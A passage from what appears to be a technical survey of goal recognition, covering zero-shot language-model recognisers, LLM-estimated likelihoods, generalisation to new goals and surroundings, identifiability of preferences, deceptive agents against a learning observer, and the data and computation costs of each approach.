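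T5 outperformed six methods that didn't use language, and adding the evidence against goals improved it further. Unlike an LSTM, T5 also compares all the actions in a trace with each other, so its lead might not come from what it learned from text.

### Language models without training on the task

Later language models can attempt goal recognition zero-shot, meaning from written instructions alone, with no worked examples. In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 (its leading model at the time) and GPT-OSS-20B (an open-weight model), and Alibaba's small Qwen 3.5-9B.

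The prompt first gives the model the role of a planning expert and describes the information it will receive. The next instructions are to score every candidate goal between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and to list the goals that share the highest score. The problem follows, with the domain description, objects, starting state, candidate goals and observed actions. The last part sets the reply format, with the scores first and an explanation at the end.

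The problems came from four domains. Blocksworld had about 20 candidate goals, Campus had two, and Driverlog, which involves trucks and packages, had about seven. Dock-Worker Robots also had about seven, but its plans averaged 52 actions. The table shows percentage accuracy over all problems.

| Actions visible | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
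| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

These scores favour long lists, because an answer only has to include the true goal to count as correct. In Blocksworld with a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS listed 6.6 goals on average and included the true one 63 percent of the time. A random list of that length would include it about 33 percent of the time, so the model's score is less impressive than it looks. In one problem, the model treated the observed actions as inconsistent and so gave every goal an equal score, which automatically counts as correct because it names every candidate.

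Precision corrects for the length of the list of goals. With 10 percent of the actions visible, precision was 39 percent for the landmark method, 28 percent for GPT-OSS, 16 percent for GPT-4o and 15 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-OSS overtook the landmark method only when the whole plan was visible, at 94 percent against 89. GPT-5.4's drop in accuracy between 10 and 30 percent observability is also misleading, because its lists shrank from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and its precision rose from 15 to 22 percent.

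GPT-4o must have made some use of the additional actions, because its lists shrank from 4.1 goals to 1.8 between the lowest and highest observability while its accuracy stayed the same. Shortening the lists at random would have reduced its accuracy from 44 to about 19 percent. Gusmão and colleagues conclude from the unchanged accuracy that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge and did not use the additional actions. That conclusion fits Dock-Worker Robots better, where GPT-4o's precision was 13 percent even with the complete plan visible, and guessing among seven goals would give about 14.

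GPT-OSS outperformed GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 is the more capable model in general. This may be because GPT-OSS reasoned before giving its scores. It produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens, or pieces of text, per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o, and most of this was probably reasoning that came before the scores. The prompt's format put the explanation after the scores, too late to affect them. Producing more text isn't enough by itself, because Qwen produced even more and often returned an empty reply. The researchers propose testing a prompt that asks for the reasoning first.

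The prompt also omitted the fact that actions could be missing from the trace. Some models noticed that the visible actions could not directly follow one another, and in one case Qwen declared the sequence impossible and refused to continue. A clearer prompt might therefore raise the scores at low observability. Stronger models have also appeared since May 2026, so the table covers only these four models and does not measure what language models can now do.

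### Likelihoods from a language model

A language model can also supply the likelihoods, with the posterior calculated by Bayes' rule. In an early example, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled a person who gives instructions to an assistant. GPT-3 estimated how probable each instruction was, and Bayesian inverse planning combined these estimates with the evidence from actions. Later systems also use language models to estimate the likelihoods of actions. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model estimates the probability of each action under every hypothesis about the agent's preferences, and a program applies Bayes' rule. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model's likelihoods in place of a policy that depends on the agent's goal and beliefs.

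These systems still need somebody to decide which variables matter. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate this step too. A language model proposes a small Bayesian network, suggests possible values for its hidden variables, and estimates the conditional probabilities that an expert would otherwise have written. A program combines them and calculates

U = −H − α × (number of hidden mental variables),

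where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0.693 for two equally probable answers. The constant α penalises complicated models. If U is too low, AutoToM adds another variable or an earlier event and tries again.

In one example, a monkey damages a florist's roses without the florist noticing. The florist then starts to arrange them, and the question is whether the florist believes they are fresh. AutoToM's first network contained only the state of the roses and the florist's observation and belief. It gave each answer a probability of 0.5, so U was −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore added the florist's action and goal, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses they knew were damaged.

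With GPT-4o supplying the estimates, AutoToM correctly answered 80.9 percent of questions across five benchmarks about beliefs, goals and other mental states. GPT-4o alone scored 63.4 percent. The gain was largest on MMToM-QA, which has very long descriptions (from 44.0 to 75.5 percent), and smallest on BigToM, the source of the florist story (from 82.4 to 86.9 percent). Both systems used the same language model, so the improvement must come from how AutoToM divides up the problem and from the extra model calls. Networks that people specified by hand scored 82.7 percent, only slightly more than the automatic ones.

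However, the stopping rule favours confident answers whether or not they are right. At the same cost of 0.04, AutoToM would have accepted its first network if either answer had reached a probability of about 0.64. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, and such an error could end the search too early.

Language models can also supply the alternative actions used in inverse planning. The softmax formula calculates the probability of an action by comparing it with the other actions the agent could have taken. In a maze these are a few moves, but in a conversation there is no complete list. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses a language model to generate a small set of alternatives suited to the situation.

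*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) replaces the list of goals with short programs that a language model writes to explain the agent's behaviour. Each program predicts one action at a time, which gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With five possible actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action gets 0.9 and each of the others gets 0.025. If two programs have equal priors, one that predicts nine out of ten actions correctly becomes 36² = 1,296 times as probable as one that predicts seven. The best program can end up with a probability close to 1 even if none of the programs resembles how the agent decides, just as a wrong goal can when the list omits the true one.

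## Generalising to new goals, places and agents

Researchers have tested most goal recognisers on cases that resemble the training examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the cases a model is used on. The four kinds that matter here are new candidate goals, new surroundings, agents that choose differently, and agents that react to the observer. The table shows what each design needs, in principle, to cope with them.

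| What changes | Hand-specified model | Direct classifier | Learned likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate goals | A new entry in the list | A new output and labelled traces, unless the outputs stand for parts of goals | Nothing, if the goal is an input and resembles the training goals |
| Surroundings | A new map or domain description | New labelled traces, unless the map is an input | New traces, unless the map is an input |
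| How agents choose | New costs or a new rule of choice | New labelled traces | New traces for each goal |
| Whether agents react to the observer | A model of what the agent believes about the observer | Repeated retraining | Repeated retraining |

A network that accepts a new goal or map as input can still give wrong answers about it, so the table needs checking against experiments.

### New candidate goals

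GRNet can score a goal that never appeared in its training data if it has an output for each of the goal's facts. Adding a 23rd block to its Blocksworld version would create 46 new facts, because the block could be on or under any of the other 22, on the table, or clear. The network has no outputs for these facts and no inputs for the actions that move the new block.

Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, point out that GRNet's list of facts is also a problem in continuous spaces, where somebody would first have to divide the possible positions into a finite number. Their own system compares traces with each other instead of assigning them to fixed classes. This approach is known as metric learning, because the network learns a measure of distance. An LSTM turns each trace into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two traces with lists v and w is

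exp(−Σ |v(i) − w(i)|).

Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the lists differ more. The network trains on pairs of traces, labelled 1 if both agents had the same goal and 0 if they did not. To add a goal, the user can supply just one example trace. The recogniser then picks the goal whose example is most similar to the observed behaviour. If the observed trace's list differs from the tea example's by a total of 0.2 and from the coffee example's by 1.5, the similarities are 0.82 and 0.22, so the recogniser picks tea.

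These numbers aren't a posterior, because each comes from a separate comparison and they don't have to add up to 1. Low similarity to every example could therefore be a sign that the true goal is missing from the list. Shamir and Mirsky's tests don't show whether this works, because the true goal was always on the list.

GRAML has two versions. In one, a person or a planner supplies the example for each new goal. In the other, a policy that takes the goal as an input generates the examples. The table compares the percentage accuracy of the better-suited version in each setting with that of a competing method based on reinforcement learning. GRAML's figure comes first.

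| Setting | Rival | First half visible | Scattered half visible | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mazes | Q-learning tables for the new goals | 44 / 51 | 77 / 81 | 82 / 90 |
| Continuous mazes | Networks trained on the new goals | 63 / 71 | 79 / 84 | 80 / 84 |
| Parking a car | One policy with the goal as input | 45 / 49 | 88 / 56 | 89 / 71 |
| Robot arm | One policy with the goal as input | 74 / 56 | 91 / 90 | 92 / 95 |

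In the mazes, the rival methods learned a new policy for every new goal, which took more than two hours. GRAML came within 4 to 8 points of them without any retraining. In the other two settings, the rival method was a single policy that could accept new goals, as a learned likelihood can. GRAML generated its examples with the same kind of policy, so its large lead in parking probably comes from comparing whole traces instead of scoring individual actions. The standard deviations in accuracy across problems were around 20 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

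GRAML does much better on new goals than the LSTM for picture puzzles, which identified none of its 150 new goals, but GRAML also receives an example of each one. In the parking task, its accuracy rose with the number of goals used in training and fell as the list of candidates grew. Shamir and Mirsky warn that it may fail on goals in an area that no training trace covered. The mazes and the car park stayed the same between training and testing, so the results don't show how well GRAML handles new places.

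### New surroundings

When a wall moves, the same goal requires different actions. A planner can recalculate them from the new map, but a network must have learned how obstacles affect paths in general. The evidence from navigation is mixed. Maynard and colleagues' network for many maps did no better than guessing at the start of a path, while WoRD worked on roundabouts left out of its training data.

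Two benchmarks from 2021 test such transfer with a method from infant psychology. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them. The benchmarks show a program several recordings of an agent, followed by one ending that fits the earlier behaviour and one that doesn't. The program passes if its measure of surprise, such as prediction error, is higher for the ending that doesn't fit.

In *AGENT*, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) used 3D animations with walls, ramps, gaps and bridges. In one scenario, an agent jumps over a wall to reach an object, and then the wall disappears. Going straight to the object is now consistent with the agent's earlier behaviour, while jumping is not, even though the jump looks more familiar.

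Shu and colleagues compared an extended version of ToMnet with an inverse planner with a built-in physics simulation. The network was reasonably accurate when the test trials resembled its training trials, but did less well when the physical situation or the scenario differed. The inverse planner generalised better in both cases. Its designers had built in knowledge of planning and physics, which the network had to learn from the animations. The comparison therefore shows how useful correct prior knowledge is, but doesn't set a limit on what networks can learn.

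The other benchmark, the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, separates training from testing more sharply. Its 28,000 training episodes teach skills one at a time. In some, an agent repeatedly picks the same one of two objects right next to it. In others, it walks around walls to reach a single object. A test may require both skills, with the agent crossing a maze to reach its favourite of two objects.

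Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks with designs inspired by ToMnet. Later attempts include a video transformer from 2022 and a network called IRENE. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling built IRENE to process the relations between objects, and describe it in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (2024). *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) used a hand-specified model instead. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each system gave the unexpected ending the higher surprise score. Guessing would score 50%.

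| What the test requires | Networks, 2021 | Video transformer, 2022 | IRENE, 2024 | Hand-specified model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents prefer particular objects | 26–48 | 81 | 49 | 99.7 |
| Different agents have different preferences | 48–50 | 49 | 75 | 99.2 |
| Agents settle for another object if the favourite is out of reach | 74–82 | 86 | 86 | 99.7 |
| Efficient agents stay efficient | 83–89 | 77 | 95 | 96.0 |
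| Agents use a key only when a barrier blocks the way | 67–80 | 85 | 72 | 98.5 |

The network scored 26 percent because it had learned to predict the place instead of the object. During the eight introductory recordings of the preference test, the agent's favourite object stayed in roughly the same place, and then the two objects swapped positions. The other two networks from 2021 mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before.

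The hand-specified model uses the same softmax rule as Baker and colleagues, but instead of fixing β in advance, it estimates β and preferences separately for each agent, updating both from the introductory recordings. If an agent has wandered in all eight recordings, its estimated β is low, and another detour is not very surprising under the model. The model can therefore adapt to an unfamiliar agent, as long as the agent differs in ways that the model's parameters can represent.

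Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model exact object positions and hand-written rules for movement, keys and barriers. They also fitted small classifiers to synthetic data to turn the model's probabilities into surprise scores. Bortoletto and colleagues chose not to compare IRENE with this model because the synthetic data resembled the test set and the scoring method was different. The exact positions can't explain the gap, since IRENE also received the position, colour and shape of every object.

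No network in the table did well on both tests of preferences. IRENE's results are puzzling because the network seemed to connect preferences with particular agents, yet scored no better than chance on whether agents have preferences at all. The objects moved around more in the recordings for the test with several agents, which may have made the preferences easier to learn. But IRENE may also have reacted only to the appearance of a new agent. When Bortoletto and colleagues removed all information about relations between distant objects, IRENE's score on the several-agent test rose to 98 percent, while its score on one of the tests of efficient movement fell from 98 to 32 percent.

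Average scores can also hide shortcuts. When the researchers trained IRENE only on examples of an agent walking to a single object, its average on the key-and-barrier tests rose by about 16 points. In two of those three tests, a network can succeed by always predicting that the agent will go straight to the object, so a network that has learned nothing about barriers has an advantage.

These networks learned only from the benchmark's episodes, so the results don't show how well much larger models with broader training would do. The AGENT results are even harder to update. Bortoletto and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no other paper had used that benchmark, probably because its code was unavailable and they had found the results extremely difficult to reproduce.

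### Agents that choose differently

Two people can pursue the same goal in the same kitchen and still act differently. Elhadad and colleagues' park test showed how much such differences can matter, but most planning benchmarks include only one sequence of actions for each problem. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, argue that existing datasets also reflect the biases of the planners that generated them, because nearly all of those planners search in a similar way. The objection applies to GRNet's tests too, since both planners used in them rely on heuristic search.

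Abdelwahed and colleagues used a planner that returns several plans for one problem to generate five plans for each goal, then removed some of the actions at random. In one example, an agent stacks blocks to spell a word, and half of its actions are visible. A landmark-based recogniser identified the word from only one of the five plans. A conventional benchmark containing just one of these plans would have recorded a success or a failure depending on which plan it included.

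The researchers then measured how consistently the landmark recogniser succeeded across all five versions of a problem. The table gives the percentage of selected goals that were correct under increasingly strict requirements.

| Actions visible | At least one version solved | At least three solved | All five solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 31 | 13 |
| 30% | 78 | 61 | 35 |
| 50% | 90 | 80 | 54 |
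| 70% | 95 | 90 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 93 |

Some of the fall from 57 to 13 percent is unavoidable. A recogniser that had an even chance of solving each version, purely by luck, would solve at least one of five for 97 percent of goals and all five for 3 percent. Each version also shows a different random selection of actions. With the complete plans visible, the score falls by only two points, so much of the fall with 10 percent of actions visible may come from which actions remained rather than from how the agent planned.

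Comparing these results with those on the older problems doesn't settle the matter either, because the older accuracy falls within the range of the new ones. Abdelwahed and colleagues report 85 percent accuracy on the older problems with a tenth of the actions visible. On the new problems, accuracy ranges from 89 percent when only one of a problem's five versions must be solved to 76 percent when all five must be.

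The study makes a good case that benchmarks with one trace per goal are too narrow. But it tested only the landmark recogniser, so it doesn't show that neural networks fail when agents choose different plans. Running GRNet on the same sets of five plans would test this more directly, particularly if its training plans all came from another planner.

### Whether behaviour alone can reveal a goal

More varied traces help only if the observer knows how the agents' actions relate to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't supply this knowledge. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which says how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into a policy π. The observer sees only the policy,

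π = p(R),

and has to work out both p and R.

Even if an observer knows what an agent would do in every possible situation, that behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces exactly this behaviour by ignoring the reward and always following the same policy. This ambiguity is worse than not knowing which exit a car will take at a roundabout, which becomes clear once the car turns off.

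A person who reaches for the kettle and then the mug may want tea and be good at making it. They may instead want to avoid tea but be so bad at this that every action brings them closer to having it, or they may want nothing in particular and be acting out of habit. All three explanations can predict the same actions for the rest of the person's life.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account would not pick out the realistic one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the competent tea drinker and the incompetent tea avoider are almost equally simple, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra instructions. The account based on habit is close to the simplest possible, since it needs little beyond the policy itself. A realistic account would also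 have to specify the person's biases and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that this makes it more complicated than the absurd accounts.

To infer goals from behaviour, an observer has to assume something about what agents want or how well they pursue it. Inverse planning makes this assumption explicit with its rule that agents are more likely to take better actions. A direct classifier instead learns how goals relate to behaviour from its labels. If somebody recorded what each person in a kitchen was actually trying to make, the data show how people act under each goal, and nobody has to assume that they act efficiently. This works only if the labels are right and new people behave like those in the training data. If annotators guessed the goals by watching, the labels contain the annotators' assumptions about rationality.

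In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a partial assumption is enough. They simulated 12 kinds of agent in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also chose their actions with some randomness.

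A neural network learned how each agent planned, and the researchers then worked backwards through it to find the rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour. In one version, the network was first trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards. In another, it had no known rewards but started out imitating a perfect planner, on the assumption that the agent was close to optimal. A third version used neither known rewards nor this starting point. For comparison, the researchers used an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-optimal behaviour. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

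| Method | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned planner, agent assumed near-optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows the identifiability problem in practice. The network without either assumption was the best at predicting what the agents would do after the walls had moved. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72 percent of actions correctly, compared with 62 and 64 percent for the two versions that used an assumption. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Good predictions of an agent's next move are therefore weak evidence that a network has found the agent's goal. This also matters for networks such as ToMnet when they train only on actions.

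The other rows suggest that a modest assumption can be enough. Shah and colleagues are nevertheless cautious, because they consider the loss of precision from learning the biases larger than the benefit. With a perfect agent, the exact planner recovered 98 percent of the possible reward and the learned planners only 86 to 87 percent. Their conclusion holds for the agents without noise, including the biased ones, but the exact planner did far worse on most of the noisy agents. A hand-specified model that estimated each agent's noise, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model does, might have avoided many of those errors.

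All the agents in these experiments were simulated, and each one planned the same way in every grid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this consistency is a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks. How someone plans a walk may reveal little about how they plan a month's work.

### Agents that react to the observer

Everything so far assumes that the agent behaves as it would if nobody were watching. An agent that wants to hide its goal can mislead the observer by acting in ways the observer's model associates with a different goal. In the earlier road example, drivers took a road on 50 percent of trips to A and 80 percent of trips to B, so a driver on it had a 0.38 probability of heading for A. If drivers bound for A now always take the road to mislead the observer, the correct probability is 1 / (1 + 0.8), or 0.56. The observer can learn the new habit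 from further trips, but the drivers can then change it again.

In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this contest over 400 rounds. An agent crossed a grid to one of five possible destinations, and the observer, an LSTM used as a direct classifier, predicted the destination from roughly the first half of the path. After each round, the observer learned the true destination and trained on the full path, while the agent learned the probabilities the observer had assigned to the destinations.

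One of the deceptive methods tested assumes that the observer compares path costs, and it chooses steps that keep several destinations plausible to such an observer. It worked well at first because the LSTM had trained only on honest paths. But the method kept producing similar routes, and the LSTM gradually learned which destination they led to. A network can therefore learn to recognise deceptive behaviour if the deception follows a stable pattern and somebody later reveals the true goal.

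An agent that adjusted its route after every round hid its destination for longer, but each adjustment was a response to an earlier version of the observer, which had since improved. Cao and colleagues' own method also adjusts the starting point for these updates, based on how the observer has changed over several rounds. The observer gave this agent's true destination a lower probability than any other agent's, even at the end of the 400 rounds. Hiding its destination made the agent's paths slightly longer.

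In another test, a pursuer headed for whichever destination the observer considered most probable. The pursuer caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, though Cao and colleagues' agent, which kept adapting, escaped most often. Learning therefore still helped the observer against this agent, but more slowly.

Both sides had information they would often lack in reality. A real observer may never find out where a deceptive agent was going, and a real agent rarely sees the observer's probabilities. Cao and colleagues also tested only a neural observer. A hand-specified observer could treat deception as one way an agent might plan, but its designer would have to decide how much the agent knows about the observer and how far ahead the agent thinks.

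## The cost in data and computation

In Cao and colleagues' contest, the observer received the agent's true destination after every round, so nobody had to label the data. In other settings, somebody has to record the behaviour and establish which goal each agent was pursuing. A planner-based recogniser needs no labelled recordings, but experts have to write its model, and the planner may take a long time to make each prediction.

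### Where goal labels come from

Researchers can assign the goals, for example by asking people to make tea and recording what they do. The goal labels are then correct as long as people follow the instructions, although someone making tea on request may behave differently from someone who wants a cup. Elhadad and colleagues chose the goals of their simulated agents, so every recorded path had a known goal.

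Using the place where an agent ends up as its goal label takes less work. For their traffic recordings, Anschel and Keren used a clustering program that forms a group wherever at least five paths end within 3.5 metres of the same point. Each group became a candidate goal. Nobody has to annotate the paths, but an exit that only three people used is left out, and a driver who takes an exit by mistake is labelled with that exit as the goal. The original Crystal Island labels had a similar fault, because a pupil who met the cook by accident counted as having wanted to.

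People can also state their own goals, as later Crystal Island players did in the game's planning tool. These labels are closer to what people intend, but stating a goal takes effort, and people don't always update their answers.

Finally, a planner can produce the behaviour. For GRNet, Chiari and colleagues used the planner LPG to find up to four plans for each problem. A planner can generate any number of examples with perfectly accurate labels, but training still requires the expert's domain description, and the network learns how the planner acts instead of how people act.

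### How many examples a network needs

Chiari and colleagues measured how GRNet's accuracy depends on the amount of training data in Satellite, a planning domain about satellites that take pictures. With 11,000 examples, a fifth of the full set of 55,000, accuracy was below 40 percent whether GRNet received 30, 50 or 70 percent of the actions. With 33,000 examples, it exceeded 60 percent. With the full set, it reached 72, 84 and 94 percent respectively. Doubling the full set added little.

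The landmark method, which uses a hand-specified model, scored 69, 83 and 90 percent on the same problems without any training examples, though these figures count ties as correct. In this domain, the network needed well over 11,000 examples to match it, and tens of thousands more gave the network a lead of only one to three percentage points. The network's lead was larger in the other five domains.

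The curve describes one training method, so it doesn't show the minimum data a network needs. For example, Olivato and colleagues' loss function made GRNet much more accurate in Logistics when the network was trained on only part of the usual data.

Networks trained for narrower tasks need far fewer examples. Elhadad and colleagues trained each behavioural cloning policy on either seven paths in their 9-by-9 grid or 150 movements for the robot arm. Each policy covered a single goal in a single environment, while GRNet must handle many different problems in its domain.

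Reinforcement learning needs a lot of practice but no recordings. In the same grid, the Q-learning recogniser had to try actions about 200,000 times before its values settled. That many trials are easy to run in a simulator but impractical in a real kitchen.

### Using assumptions to save data

Some hand-specified models also need recordings of behaviour. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares neural networks with rule-based models of highway drivers, whose parameters the researchers fitted to recorded traffic. A rule-based model has only a few parameters to fit because people have already written the rules, so it should need less data than a network if those rules are roughly right.

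*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a simulation of human-robot interaction. A robot car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes and a human driver behind it. The robot does best by moving into the left lane in front of the driver, who then has to make room. To plan this, the robot must predict how the driver will react.

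One version of the robot used a partly hand-specified model, which assumed that the driver wants to avoid other cars, stay in lane and on the road, make progress, and avoid sharp manoeuvres. A program estimated from recordings how much weight the driver gives each goal. Another version used a neural network with three layers of 128 units to predict the driver's movements directly. Both versions started with recordings of the driver alone on the road.

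The version with written assumptions did better even before it had any recordings of the two cars together. Its assumptions included the driver's wish to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down. The network had been trained only on a driver who reacted to nobody, and its robot waited for the driver to pass.

More data didn't help the network at first. One set of recordings showed a robot driving at constant speed near a human driver, which had little effect on the driver. In another test the robot collected its own data, but it kept waiting for the driver to pass, so it never recorded a driver making room. The network matched the hand-specified model only when its training data also included recordings of a robot that already behaved optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

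That factor of ten comes from a test in which the simulated driver followed the hand-written assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in several ways, such as adding blind spots or making it plan only one step ahead. The hand-written assumptions still gave better results when data was scarce. With enough data, the network matched them in most cases but did not surpass them.

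Part of this success was accidental. When the driver was aggressive and wanted to stay in front, the hand-specified model wrongly predicted that the driver would yield. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and this prediction led it to make a merge whose benefit came later. Swamy and colleagues expect that, with enough suitable data, networks would usually perform better than hand-specified models.

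The study measured the robot's reward, not how often it identified a goal, so the factor of ten doesn't apply to goal recognition. The finding about the kind of data probably does. Thousands of recordings of ordinary mornings in a kitchen don't show what people do when the kettle is broken, whereas a planner can compute an alternative plan from the description of the kitchen.

### Training a network on a theory first

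A hand-specified model can also give a network a useful starting point. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, studied choices between gambles, such as whether to take $0 for certain or an even chance of winning or losing $100. They used a psychological model called BEAST, which combines each gamble's expected value with four common biases, including a tendency to expect the worst outcome.

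The researchers generated about 100,000 gambling problems and had BEAST predict what share of people would choose each option. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions, then continued training it on real people's choices, making only very small changes to the weights. This let the network correct BEAST's mistakes without losing what it had learned from BEAST.

On a competition dataset with only 90 problems, a similar network trained on human choices alone had a root-mean-square error of 27 percentage points in predicting the share of people who chose a gamble. BEAST alone had an error of 10 points, and the network trained first on BEAST's predictions and then on human choices had an error of 7 points.

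To find out how long the head start lasts, Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. This took roughly 10,000 people, with an average of 16 participants per problem and 20 problems per participant. Each was paid $0.75, or about $8,000 in total, before bonuses. The table shows typical errors on problems left out of training.

| Share of the human training data used | Without BEAST | With BEAST first |
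|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 100 problems) | 20 points | 13 points |
| 100% (about 10,400 problems) | 9.7 points | 9.7 points |

The theory helped a lot when human data was scarce but hardly at all when data was plentiful. It also shortened training on the full dataset.

The same method could work for goal recognition. The network would first train on examples from a planner, as GRNet did, and then on recordings of people to correct its predictions of how people act. The gambling results don't show how much this would save, because sequences of actions vary much more than choices between two options.

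*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) lists large networks trained on records of human behaviour as another source of artificial behaviour, besides theories. One such network, Centaur, can generate responses for any psychological experiment that researchers can express in words. The paper adds that researchers must keep checking any such simulator against human data that was not used to train it. Researchers who use artificial examples therefore need fewer recordings, but they still need some.

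### Computation before and during use

A recogniser can do its computing in advance, when somebody asks for a prediction, or both. Maynard and colleagues give rough average times for their navigation tests. If a method takes T seconds to prepare and t seconds per prediction, and a planner takes 1 second per prediction with no preparation, the method starts to save time after

n = T / (1 − t)

predictions. The last column of the table applies this formula.

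| Method | Preparation | Each prediction | Predictions needed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner's method with a planner | none | 1 s | – |
| Table of path costs | 7 s | 10 µs | about 7 |
| Fully connected network, one map | 10 s | 10 µs | about 10 |
| Convolutional network, one map | 10 s | 4 ms | about 10 |
| LSTM, one map | 30 s | 4 ms | about 30 |
| Convolutional network, many maps | 20 min | 4 ms | about 1,200 |

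The network for many maps has therefore saved as much time as its 20 minutes of training took after about 1,200 predictions. This comparison leaves out accuracy, and the network's predictions at the start of a path were no better than guesses.

The table of path costs involves no learning, yet it is as fast as the fastest network and takes less time to prepare. Much of the networks' speed therefore comes from doing the computation in advance. A network that works on any map doesn't need a new table for each one, but training it takes 20 minutes, about as long as preparing tables for 171 maps at 7 seconds each.

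Path costs are easy to store because a map has few positions. A map with 4,096 squares and five destinations needs a table of at most 20,480 numbers. In Blocksworld, 22 blocks can form a single tower in about 10^21 orders, so nobody could store a cost for every arrangement. Maynard and colleagues know of no general way to calculate accurate plan costs in advance for domains other than navigation.

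Networks have a much larger advantage in such domains. In Maynard and colleagues' four other domains, training took about a minute and each prediction about a millisecond, while the planner needed minutes and sometimes hours per prediction. Training a network and making one prediction with it could therefore take less time than a single prediction by the planner. The planner in these tests looked for optimal plans. One that accepted suboptimal plans would be faster, though Maynard and colleagues doubt that it would take less than several minutes.

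GRNet's advantage over the landmark method is smaller, at about 1.1 seconds per problem. GRNet takes 0.06 seconds on average and the landmark method takes 1.158 seconds. These times exclude producing the training examples and training the network. If LPG needed one second per example, producing 55,000 examples would take about 15 hours, and GRNet would have to solve about 50,000 problems to save that much time. Gusmão and colleagues point out that a program can extract a problem's landmarks once, before anyone observes the agent, so the landmark method could also do part of its work in advance.

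### The cost of adding goals

Recognisers with a separate policy for each goal must be trained again for every goal. In Elhadad and colleagues' grid, behavioural cloning took about 5 seconds per goal and Q-learning about 300. At these rates, training for 100 goals would take about 8 minutes with behavioural cloning and more than 8 hours with Q-learning. The two other imitation methods, which also use a simulator during training, took about 60 and 240 seconds per goal.

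A single policy that takes the goal as an input avoids this repetition. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained one for about 2 million steps to steer a ball to any point in a four-room maze. A policy for one particular point took about 300,000 steps, so the shared policy would need less training than separate policies once there were about seven goals. This estimate is rough because it relies on one successful run. In another run with the same goal, the single-goal policy had not learned the task after 2 million steps, probably because it received a useful reward only on reaching the goal.

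The number of goals can also affect how long each prediction takes. Ramírez and Geffner's method runs a planner twice for each candidate goal, while GRNet processes the trace once and then adds up a few outputs for each goal. Anschel and Keren describe WoRD's update time as insensitive to the number of candidates, but in their measurements it rises with each added goal. The table gives times in milliseconds.

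| Method | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter | 0.85 | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| Kalman filter | 0.96 | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| Direct classifier | 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| WoRD | 6.8 | 10.3 | 12.2 |
| Reverse Diffuser | 111 | 169 | 199 |

In these tests, a new observation arrived about every 10 milliseconds, and with three or four goals WoRD was slightly too slow to use every one. This matters little in practice, because a pedestrian's destination doesn't change every hundredth of a second, so the system can skip some updates. Generating 25 paths per goal instead of 50 cuts the time by about 40 percent, but in the two-goal world it lowered accuracy from 93.1 to 91.2 percent.

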